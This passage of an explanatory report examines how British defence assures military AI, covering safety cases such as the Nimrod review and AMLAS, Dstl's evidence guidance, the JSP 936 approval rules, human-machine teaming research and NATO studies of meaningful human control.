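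Their criticism seems fair as a description of engineering practice, but a through-life process may not be enough for general-purpose models. Engineers can predict what a crack in a fan blade will do, whereas model developers mostly can't predict which training choices will produce a dangerous ability. For now, developers may have to rely heavily on tests after training.

### Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

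The most serious objection to safety cases is that people write them to confirm what they already believe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and a poor ability to express uncertainty. A notorious example of this bias comes from the British military.

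On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire in the air over Helmand in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Enemy fire played no part. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

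The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to the Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Review said that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the work became a "tick-box" exercise. In a speech published as UK Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave later described the result as a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not". He also pointed to funding cuts and constant reorganisation in the Ministry of Defence at the time, and to the ministry's decision to outsource the safety case.

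The reply to the objection starts from the same Review, which found that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. So Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had done the work and wanted the practice reformed. One of his 84 recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases", presumably to make authors look for danger. The government rejected the new name but accepted 80 of the recommendations, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up in 2010.

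York's researchers call the same failing "paper safety" and argue that engineers can avoid it by building the safety argument while they design the system, when a bad finding can still change the design. The Nimrod safety case was written when the aircraft had already been flying for decades. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar objection about AI companies. He expects that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, and he would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

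That answer only partly meets Greenblatt's point. People who start early can also persuade themselves early, and every AMLAS pattern begins with the claim that the component, the data or the model is good enough. The method has some protections against this. Verifiers work independently on data the developers have not seen, and teams must write down their assumptions and justify any gap between the data they wanted and the data they got. But a team that was sure of the answer could still fill in all 34 documents.

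SMIRK is a useful case because nobody involved seems to have been careless or cynical. The team completed every document and met its own limit. Its summary did not draw attention to the road worker, but the team published the counts, so an outsider can find him there. A safety case is much better protected against wishful thinking if someone with no stake in the result can read the evidence.

### Has anyone tested whether it works?

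York's programme included 26 demonstrator projects across shipping, space and healthcare, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. These projects belong to the programme as a whole, so they are not 26 uses of AMLAS. SMIRK used the complete AMLAS method, and the railway study adapted SACE. Hawkins and colleagues said in 2021 that they would validate AMLAS through case studies in several fields.

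Case studies can show that a method is usable, but without a comparison they cannot show that it finds faults a competent team would otherwise miss. No independent, controlled test of whether AMLAS does this appears to have been published. Such a test would not be very hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in several models and their data, such as mislabelled pictures or a missing group of pedestrians, then give the same models to teams with and without AMLAS and count the planted faults each team found. The results would be more informative than more completed safety cases.

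Finding companies to take part might be the harder problem. Borg and colleagues reported that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for software that runs only in a simulator. The team had to remove most of the record of which partner did what, and added a warning against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

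## Dstl's assurance guidance and the Ministry of Defence's rules

York's method produces a safety case, but in British defence the Ministry of Defence decides who must read it and who may reject the system. Dstl, the ministry's laboratory, described what counts as good evidence in a plain-language guide in 2021. The ministry later wrote rules that name the officials who approve a system.

### What Dstl counts as evidence

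Dstl distinguishes process evidence from product evidence. Process evidence shows how people developed the system, including records that they followed their plan and, to a limited extent, the supplier's track record. Product evidence comes from testing and using the system. An assurance case generally needs both, since a careful firm can still produce a poor classifier and a test covers only the conditions it was run in. For the mine-hunting boat, process evidence might be that three people separately labelled each training picture and someone looked into every disagreement. The run of 150 dummy mines is product evidence.

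The guide also distinguishes the algorithm from the system. In Dstl's usage, an algorithm turns an input into an output, such as a picture into the label "mine". Engineers build it into a larger design, a step Dstl calls integration, and the operator sees the resulting system. Dstl also wants confidence in the training data, the computer and the other systems the boat will meet at sea.

Evidence about one of these often doesn't apply to another. Developers might train the classifier on a powerful machine ashore and then load it onto a small computer that stores numbers less precisely, which could change a borderline classification from "mine" to "rock". Dstl therefore suggests running most or all of the algorithm's tests on the hardware that will go to sea. Developers should test again whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes.

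To plan tests of the algorithm, Dstl divides up everything the software could receive:

- The input domain is anything the program will accept, including random speckle that no camera would produce.
- The operational domain is what the program should expect in use, such as seabed pictures from every kind of water where the navy works.
- The failure domain is the part of the operational domain that results from a fault elsewhere, such as pictures from a cracked lens.
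- The adversarial domain is the part that an enemy arranges, such as a mine shaped like a boulder.

A million pictures of random speckle might cover the input domain evenly but give no evidence about silt. Dstl therefore also wants coverage that suits the task, such as similar numbers of pictures from each kind of water.

The advice on integration is probably the most useful part for a project with a doubtful classifier. Engineers can add a simple monitor, written as conventional software, that overrides the AI when something goes wrong. On the boat, the monitor could apply the safety case's rule to stop when visibility falls below four metres. An engineer can check that rule line by line, so the team needs less confidence in the classifier. Dstl acknowledges that a system that spends most of its time safely stopped is of little use. This boat might hardly move in an estuary. Stopping can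 also be unsafe, as in Dstl's example of a car on a level crossing, and a boat in a shipping lane has the same problem.

Dstl's guide does not define an "appropriate" algorithm for a given system, and it has no good answer for two systems that work well alone but fail when they interact. In 2021 Dstl found no consensus on good practice for AI like the one engineers in older fields can rely on, so each team had to argue its own case. The guide sets no pass marks and does not name anyone who should judge that case.

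### The five principles of 2022

The Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles for military AI. They came out of more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts, which the ministry ran with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. The centre's research suggested that a framework should build on existing military doctrine, law and lines of accountability, according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), which appears under the centre's later name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

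In brief, the principles are:

- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must assess the good and bad effects of a system on people throughout its life.
- **Responsibility:** particular people must answer for the outcomes and have defined means of control.
- **Understanding:** the people concerned must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them.
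- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The ministry worded these as obligations, so they are firmer than the questions in the Australian ethics method. But like the Australian facets, they have no thresholds. Reliability is the closest to algorithmic assurance, while responsibility and human-centricity are mainly about people and organisations.

The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, as long as there is "context-appropriate human involvement". It compared AI with electricity, arguing that planners of a major system don't begin by asking whether electricity would make it unsafe, because engineers deal with that during design. The comparison is weak, since engineers have long known how to test a circuit, whereas the ministry's own laboratory had written six months earlier that no agreed good practice existed for AI.

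### One boat under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence then set out detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024), usually called JSP 936, for Joint Service Publication. It covers systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to language models used in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

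If the Royal Navy wants the mine-hunting boat, the project team must take legal advice and assess the ethical risks at the outset, then repeat the assessment if the project changes in ways that affect the risk. The team rates the risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
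| Major | A body for the whole of Defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, here the navy, which may delegate the decision |

AI that helps to apply force, or that is novel or contentious, receives special attention. When the risk is high enough, the team must refer the project to the ministry's AI policy unit. A boat that only labels objects might not need referral, but one that also places explosive charges probably would.

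The ministry bases approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Without safeguards, the boat's risk might be rated severe, since a missed mine could sink a tanker and the classifier does badly in silt. With the rule that stops the boat in cloudy water, the team could reasonably call the risk moderate, and the navy could then approve its own boat. The level of approval therefore depends partly on the team's confidence in a safeguard that, at the outset, nobody has tested at sea. SMIRK's safety cage, which made the braking system miss more people, shows that such confidence can be misplaced. A team that discovered a similar problem would have to reassess the risk and perhaps seek approval at a higher level.

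The Ministry of Defence then sets duties for the rest of the boat's life. The compulsory ones include these:

| Stage | Duty | What it could mean for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Analyse the hazards AI introduces; define the operating context, including the spread of training and test data | State how many pictures come from each kind of water |
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate; record where they came from | Give a separate team pictures the developers have never seen |
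| Verification and validation | Demonstrate performance across the operating context and at its edges, and safe behaviour outside it | Run trials at four metres' visibility, then in silt, where the boat should stop |
| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance | Log water clarity and send divers to check a sample of "rocks" |
| Update | Test old behaviour as well as new | After training on estuary pictures, test again in the clear bay |

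The duty to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the operating context could have revealed the failure in the estuary, because the boat's developers would have had to test it in water it was not designed for and show what it did. Neither the Australian ethics checklist nor the risk matrix includes such a test.

The section on data in JSP 936 also draws on research. It recommends the same four tests of data as AMLAS and, in a footnote, credits the same paper, by Dstl's Rob Ashmore and two York academics. Dstl's guide also lists the paper as a reference but does not mention AMLAS.

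### How much evidence is enough

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system in proportion to how much people rely on it. It sets no pass mark, and the person who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate. When AI replaces a person or an older machine, the team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. For the mine-hunting boat, that would mean a comparison with divers, which is useful only if someone has measured how often divers miss mines in the same water.

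Teams must test, but they "should", rather than must, provide evidence for why the tests are sufficient. For safety-related AI, teams must cover the risks in the wider safety case for the equipment, which would include that reasoning. For other uses, a project could meet the compulsory testing duties without explaining why its tests were enough. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may also adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

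These rules are hardest to meet when forces buy equipment urgently. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a discussion that May about equipment needed quickly for operations. One participant said that rushed testing makes it harder to measure a system's predictability, and that more explainability might be needed to compensate. But the ministry acknowledges in JSP 936 that explaining a learned model's individual decisions can be impossible, which makes testing critically important. A navy that bought the mine classifier in a hurry could end up with neither good tests nor good explanations. The minutes also record a view that trading robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable.

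Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI systems from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as those built within the ministry (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). The American think tank CSIS, in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, notes that a model which tested well can fail six months into use, and argues that contracts do not yet reflect the duty to monitor performance. JSP 936 recommends only considering access to data and algorithms in contracts. If the boat's maker withholds its training images, the navy may never learn that none of them shows silt.

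### The senior officers and their first report

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors could check.

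This officer would not test the boat's classifier or certify the boat. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on these officers' work, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative". They are not responsible for assuring individual systems, and staff manage most risks locally. Someone in the project team or a specialist unit would still have to notice that the pictures all came from clear water.

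By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, among them the three armed services, Dstl and the body that runs Britain's nuclear warhead work. More than half had introduced AI ethics guidance or training. Several had updated their policies, and some had adapted a central assurance framework to their needs. A minority were not yet using AI.

The ministry calls this a "formative stage". Every statement described a shortage of qualified people, which the report identifies as the most significant challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. Forums for sharing experience of suppliers were planned but not yet set up, and turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses remained "an ongoing task".

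The report is much less useful as evidence that the rules work. It does not give the number of AI systems in use, their risk ratings, or how many went to ministers or were refused. It bases its conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity on the organisations' own statements, which it only summarises. It also promises action on "the report's recommendations" without listing any, so outsiders will struggle to check next year whether the ministry has carried them out.

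The ministry has also not published all of the rules. It planned to develop the detailed guidance, Part 2 of JSP 936, during 2024. The *Supporting Resources* page of a website of ethics training material lists Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit. Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, refers project teams to a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2 and to a library of past cases that "may not be open to the public". As of October 2026, the toolkit still appears not to be public. It presumably contains the criteria for rating risks, so an outsider cannot tell why a boat would be rated "moderate" rather than "major".

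Dstl helped to make a publicly available set of ethics playing cards as part of an AI research project. Teams use them to start discussions early, but the cards don't replace a risk assessment. The Defence AI Centre, which helps to put the policy into practice, has published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* organised around a system's life cycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

A 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary that lists only some of the eight. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. They closely read the requirements rather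 than studying projects, so their analysis identifies where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

### Who can check from outside

The ministry rates its own systems, approves them and reports on its own progress. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended the "three lines" model from the private sector, in which the people who take a risk manage it, a separate function oversees them, and auditors check both. Under JSP 936, the project team and the senior officer fill the first two roles. Independent ethics assurance is recommended, not required, and only for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk, and teams that regularly produce AI.

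The Ministry of Defence says that evidence goes to ministers and through them to Parliament. It also has a safety regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, whose assurance it described in 2022 as independent. The authority can enforce safety regulations, but it belongs to the ministry and its remit is health, safety and environmental protection. In 2022 it had yet to examine how to assure AI. Lawyers within government also review new weapons, but no body outside government has to approve the boat.

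The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry set up in 2021, is the nearest thing to outside scrutiny. Its members have included academics, a BAE Systems engineer, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The panel helped to shape the five principles, but it has no power to make decisions. The ministry chose the members, and by June 2022 they had played no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety.

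Critics also complained about the panel's secrecy, with more success. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *Military AI* (2023) that the ministry had refused to publish the panel's minutes, although independent members had repeatedly pressed for openness. The group obtained papers through a freedom of information request and published them itself. After a House of Lords committee also took up the panel's transparency, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for January recorded a call to publish as much as possible, including the minutes. By May the ministry had released the earlier minutes and promised to keep publishing them. The published minutes generally don't identify who made each comment or objection.

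The panel met less often after that. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) cover its eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, the first since February. The chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair, and the ministry had not confirmed who would take over. Members asked for more frequent meetings and asked the ministry to explain what it means by "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI", more than three years after it had adopted the principles.

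Officials told the same meeting that they wanted to update the policy, partly because of the arrival of systems like ChatGPT. Members suggested covering agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and adding case studies of how projects had applied the principles. The ministry has also committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of version 1.1 is due by November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a replacement for either document by early October.

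## Human-machine teaming in UK defence research

The Ministry of Defence's rules for approving AI came after years of British research on how people and machines should work together. In May 2018 the ministry set out its reasoning in *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note usually called JCN 1/18. Concept notes offer non-binding ideas for planning future forces. JCN 1/18 looked ahead to 2035 and drew partly on Dstl's work. The ministry expected the side with the most effective human-machine teams to have an advantage over the side with the newest algorithms, so it treated the team as the thing to design and test.

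### Which tasks go to people

The ministry judged whether a machine could do a task by how easily someone could write the task down as clear rules and measures. The mental effort a person needs is a poor guide, since insurance estimation has proved easier to automate than waiting on tables. Machines are good at searching structured records, counting and predictable movement. People do better in ambiguous situations, such as when a soldier in urban combat must decide whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. Risk also depends on context, so the ministry kept it as a human responsibility.

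The ministry rejected automating every task that could be codified and leaving people the remainder, because this tends to produce systems that are cheap but less resilient. The remaining work is often watching a screen, which holds attention badly, and someone who has been idle for hours may not understand a crisis in time to act. Automated systems also tend to fail suddenly at the limits of their abilities, so the operator has to take over at a difficult moment. People stay more alert when they are searching for something, so the ministry wanted designers to give them that kind of work.

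In 2016 trials by Dstl and the defence company Qinetiq, operators could cope with four or five systems at once, provided none of them needed concentrated attention. One person can watch video from four circling drones, but if that person has to fly one of them through difficult terrain under threat, they will neglect the other three. The Ministry of Defence therefore wanted variable autonomy, in which the operator hands the other three drones to software that raises an alert when something changes.

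Some of the ministry's evidence is out of date. It cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, but chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner probably adds little. The ministry limited its argument to narrow AI and said its assumptions would fail if machines approached general human ability. The point about attention should hold for longer, because a better machine leaves its operator with even less to do.

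The idea of human-machine teaming spread through the armed forces. The British Army (2022) subtitled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams" and thanked Dstl for its help.

### Intelligent Ship

Dstl's Intelligent Ship project applied human-machine teaming to the team that commands a warship. Dstl chose a ship because it combines many systems and roles on one platform, and large command teams now run them from two or three spaces (Dstl, 2023). Three firms received an early £1 million contract to study AI for damage control and firefighting, according to Shephard's *Dstl to fund AI in warship damage control research programme*.

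The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which runs funding competitions for the Ministry of Defence, opened the first phase of its Intelligent Ship competition in July 2019. DASA's *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* describes the goal as a network of people and machines for use from 2030 onwards. Phase 2 had £3 million in funding. *Competition document Intelligent Ship Phase 2* called for one supplier to build and evaluate the network, and several others to build "agents", programs that each help with one kind of decision. Tech Monitor reported nine winning proposals, including an agent that helps engineers control power and propulsion and another that helps plan, run and review missions.

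On a damaged ship facing an incoming missile, a propulsion agent might recommend slowing down to save an overheating gearbox while an air-defence agent recommends a fast turn. Each is right by its own measure, so a person or a machine has to choose between them. Dstl's 2021 guide had no good answer for systems that work well alone but fail together, and the Intelligent Ship project gave Dstl a place to study the problem. Julia Tagg, Dstl's technical lead on the project, said the aim was for several AI applications to make collective decisions "with and without human operator judgement", according to UKAuthority's *Dstl takes on CGI for Intelligent Ship project*.

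The IT company CGI connected the agents in a software test bed, the Intelligent Ship AI Network. Dstl then ran a naval scenario in its Command Lab simulator, with its own military advisers as the operators, and assessed how well the system performed and how usable the advisers found it. This phase ended in March 2022. The advisers may be more patient with a prototype than a tired crew at sea would be. To find out whether the agents improve decisions, Dstl would also need to run an ordinary command team through the same scenario without them.

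The clearest lesson was that people and agents should be designed as one team. In the first two phases, the developers had concentrated on getting the agents to cooperate and had "overlaid" the operators through separate screens, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*. This was close to the mistake the ministry had warned about in 2018, of automating first and fitting people in afterwards. DASA's *£1.7 million available for Intelligent Ship* therefore invited designs that treated people and agents as one team for the third phase, which began in 2023 and used air defence as its test case. That phase included ways of settling disagreements between agents and people, and was due to finish in January 2025.

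### SAPIENT

SAPIENT reduces the amount of information that reaches a person. In older surveillance systems, someone in a control room watches video from the cameras. Under SAPIENT, each sensor processes its own data, controls its own direction and zoom, and sends a short message about what it finds. Software called a fusion node combines the messages and gives the sensors broader goals, as sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) explains. The official guidance, *SAPIENT autonomous sensor system* (2024), lists a much lower mental burden on operators and lower bandwidth use among the benefits.

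The Ministry of Defence owns the architecture but lets anyone use the message format, so that products from competing firms can work together. Dstl reported that at a NATO counter-drone exercise in 2021, 17 sensor modules from different vendors connected to seven decision-making modules, and some worked together as soon as engineers plugged them in. The British Standards Institution published the format in July 2023, and a second version, BSI Flex 335 v2.0, followed on 31 March 2024. Dstl wrote the second version, adding support for moving sensors and for layers of fusion nodes that match a military chain of command.

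The ministry has made SAPIENT its standard for counter-drone equipment. According to Dstl's *Security breach averted*, Dutch forces used compliant systems to intercept unauthorised drones during the June 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, and a NATO messaging standard based on SAPIENT was forthcoming.

These results are good evidence that the equipment connects, but a standard message can carry a wrong label as easily as a right one. Dstl's slides on the NATO exercise, prepared for a university audience, list its aims as demonstrating interoperability and finding gaps in the standards. The fusion node also combines conclusions without receiving all the data behind them. Suppose a camera and a radar each report a 90 per cent chance that an object is a drone, and the chance was 50 per cent before either report. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or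 nearly 99 per cent. If both sensors misclassify the same large gull for the same reason, the second report adds nothing and the probability should stay at 90 per cent. Without the underlying data, neither the software nor the operator can easily tell these cases apart.

### When a person has control

Michael Boardman of Dstl and a co-author, Butcher, examined what a person needs to control an AI system. They distinguished meaningful control, which serves legal and ethical duties, from effective control, which makes the system work well. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a later paper by Boardman and David McNeish, also of Dstl, describes this earlier account. The later paper does not represent ministry policy.

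The account has six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A person should have freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, and enough time. They should also understand the situation and the system, and be able to predict the system's behaviour. Boardman took these ideas into NATO's work on meaningful human control.

At a hypothetical air base, an operator is formally in charge of launching interceptors but does not have time to check whether a target is hostile. The base's sensors detect an approaching drone at 1,200 metres, flying at 40 metres a second. An interceptor has to launch before the drone comes within 400 metres, which allows 20 seconds. The sensors and fusion software take eight seconds to label the drone "hostile", leaving the operator 12. The operator needs about 15 to turn a camera, look at the object and check it against the list of friendly flights. If four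 drones arrive together, the operator has three seconds for each.

| What the person needs | What the operator has |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Two buttons, "approve" and "reject" |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | A veto that works only before launch |
| Time | Three seconds for each drone |
| Understanding of the situation | Four red icons and no pictures |
| Understanding of the system | No idea which kinds of drone its developers trained it on |
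| Ability to predict its behaviour | No experience of how it labels a medical delivery drone |

If an operator approves every recommendation from software that mislabels two in every hundred friendly drones as hostile, the base will shoot down two in every hundred friendly drones, just as it would without an operator. Boardman and McNeish call this nominal human control. They use "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really influence. The Ministry of Defence had already warned in 2018 that AI could filter information until only one choice looked rational, producing "the illusion of a human made decision".

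Doubling the detection range would give the operator 42 seconds, still only about ten for each drone. A better solution may be to move the decision earlier. A commander with an hour to think could allow automatic interception only at night and inside a marked zone already closed to friendly drones. Boardman and McNeish point out that live supervision may not be possible when an attack is too fast, when there are too many machines or when an enemy cuts communications. Limits set in advance may then be the only real form of control. They also want such control to start in design and testing.

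This is the strongest argument for a flexible standard, since a rule that someone must approve each shot would again leave the operator three seconds to decide. But the argument holds only if commanders exercise judgement in the earlier decisions. A commander who signs a standard form without checking for friendly flights has no more control than that operator.

### The argument over a definition

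The ministry turned this approach into policy in June 2022, when it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign accepted that the policy set a limit but complained that it lacked detail. That September, a member of the House of Lords asked for operational guidance on what the phrase meant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

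A special House of Lords committee began examining autonomous weapons in January 2023 and reported on 1 December. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee found context-appropriate control hard to define and thought the lack of a working definition made it difficult for Britain to set policy or negotiate abroad. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with deadly force without further intervention by an operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons would do some of these tasks themselves, to varying degrees.

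In February 2024, the government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) accepted that definitions can help policymaking, but ministers feared that others would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons. They considered this a threat to British defence when Russia was at war in Ukraine and potential adversaries had made no similar commitments. They also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users applied, so a ban could cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice. They argued that the law of war already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

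The ministry explained what it meant by "context-appropriate human involvement". The context includes the purpose, surroundings, threat and risks, so a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Human involvement means that qualified, authorised people use their judgement to direct or limit a system at points throughout its life. The government agreed with the committee that people must remain accountable and that operators need training. It also promised the rules that became JSP 936.

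The objection about a weapon's potential is a fair reason to reject a ban on whole types of weapon, but a weaker reason to reject a definition, which the ministry could have used to decide when a weapon needs extra testing or a minister's approval. Refusing to define the term also makes British assurances hard to check. The UK Government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons, meaning ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that wording, a weapon could select and attack targets by itself and still not count as fully autonomous, as long as officials judged the earlier human involvement appropriate. The wording also doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs. The NATO group that included Boardman drafted requirements such as "[sufficient time]", where each project replaces the bracketed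 words with its own value.

When peers debated the report in April 2024, some wanted much more caution and others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries, Computer Weekly reported.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review praised autonomy for its "greater accuracy". An academic replied in Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* that good, current data are hard to get in war. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems. According to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), the ministry defined autonomous systems for this review as any platform or capability that can sense, decide and act partly on its own. The ministry can evidently define autonomy, but this definition covers far more than weapons and sets no limit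 on them.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by June officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. Under the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June, some weapons would strike without a person authorising each attack, according to *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's commercial blog. If this is right, the government might not need to change its formula, because limits a commander had set earlier could count as appropriate involvement.

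Britain has moved closer to the committee's position on international law. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, it joined a UN consensus on preparing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and the countries involved will consider whether to make it legally binding. The minister Luke Pollard said people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and kept the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

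Pressure for firmer limits has continued under a new government. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. In November, Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the ministry's plans and its failure to record civilian harm. Because the standard for human involvement varies with context, the ministry needs those records to judge whether the involvement it chose was enough.

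## NATO studies of human control and human-autonomy teaming

The six dimensions of control that Dstl's Michael Boardman described came from a NATO team. Several other groups under the STO's Human Factors and Medicine panel have worked on the same problem. They first studied how people and machines should divide a task, then what a person needs in order to control an AI system.

| Activity | Form | Main contribution |
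|---|---|---|
| HFM-247 | Task group on human-autonomy teaming | Team design patterns, for choosing how people and machines share work |
| HFM-ET-178 | Exploratory team | The six dimensions of human control |
| HFM-322 | Workshop in Berlin, October 2021; papers published in 2023 | Concerns about practice, such as certifying machines separately from their operators |
| HFM-330 | Task group; report of December 2025 | A working description of control, the "bowtie" model and 17 possible methods |
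| HFM-377 | Symposium on information warfare | A call for ways to measure control |

Some of the same people continued the work. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) lists the exploratory team's members as the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, Dstl, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Fraunhofer in Germany and the Swedish defence research agency. According to Boardman and McNeish's acknowledgements, all six also had people in HFM-330. Kate Devitt, who led the writing of the Australian ethics method, joined them from the Australian centre.

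### Team design patterns

Jurriaan van Diggelen, a TNO researcher, gives the example of a warship that detects small craft approaching. Most are probably fishing boats, but one is fast and probably an attack craft, and a slow, low-flying object is probably a drone. The situation is unpredictable and urgent, and it raises ethical questions. The crew has too much information, and the enemy may be trying to deceive them. Van Diggelen describes two opposite responses to such problems. One is that battle is too fast for people, so machines must act alone. The other is that people must control each attack, so states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

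Team design patterns describe the options in between. A pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide the work in a recurring situation. It usually separates direct work on the task from indirect work, such as monitoring a partner or preparing to take over. It also describes what makes the team switch from one arrangement to another.

Here is a hypothetical pattern for the warship:

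| Part of the pattern | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Too many contacts for one operator to examine in time |
| Quiet phase | Software tracks and labels every contact; the operator checks a sample of the labels |
| Trigger | Three or more contacts turn towards the ship |
| Busy phase | Software keeps labelling the clear cases; the operator examines the doubtful ones and decides on any use of force |
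| Needed beforehand | An operator who knows how the software labels fishing boats; an agreed threshold for "doubtful" |
| Weakness | An attacker who looks like a clear case gets less attention |

Suppose 12 contacts will come within range in four minutes. An operator who examines them all has 20 seconds for each. If the software classifies nine with high confidence and the operator skips those, each of the other three gets 80 seconds, which may be enough to turn a camera and look carefully. But an attack boat disguised as a fishing boat would probably be among the nine. The operator could also check two of the nine at random, which leaves 48 seconds per contact and gives a two-in-nine chance of examining the disguised boat if it is among them.

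Writing the pattern down forces a designer to make this choice openly and lets a second team propose a different trigger or a larger sample. Showing that the arrangement works still requires running operators through the scenario.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa and colleagues at TNO (2021) tested three team designs on healthcare professionals, with each design giving a software agent more autonomy than the last. The participants worked with the agent on a simulated medical triage task, under time pressure and with too few resources to follow every guideline. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they soon saw the consequences of a decision, but felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task but afterwards called them useful.

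The study gives direct evidence of how people experience these arrangements. Its finding about delay matters for military work, where it may take weeks for anyone to learn that a strike hit the wrong house. Its weakness is that people can report feeling in control when they are not, as the mine-hunting operator with the neat map would have done.

In a 2023 summary of a paper written with three colleagues, van Diggelen proposed methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control, so that designers would treat it as an aim from the start. The paper applies some of these methods to an imagined search-and-rescue task with soldiers and robots. This kind of exercise can help designers find gaps, but it cannot show how soldiers would behave.

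### When, by whom and how directly

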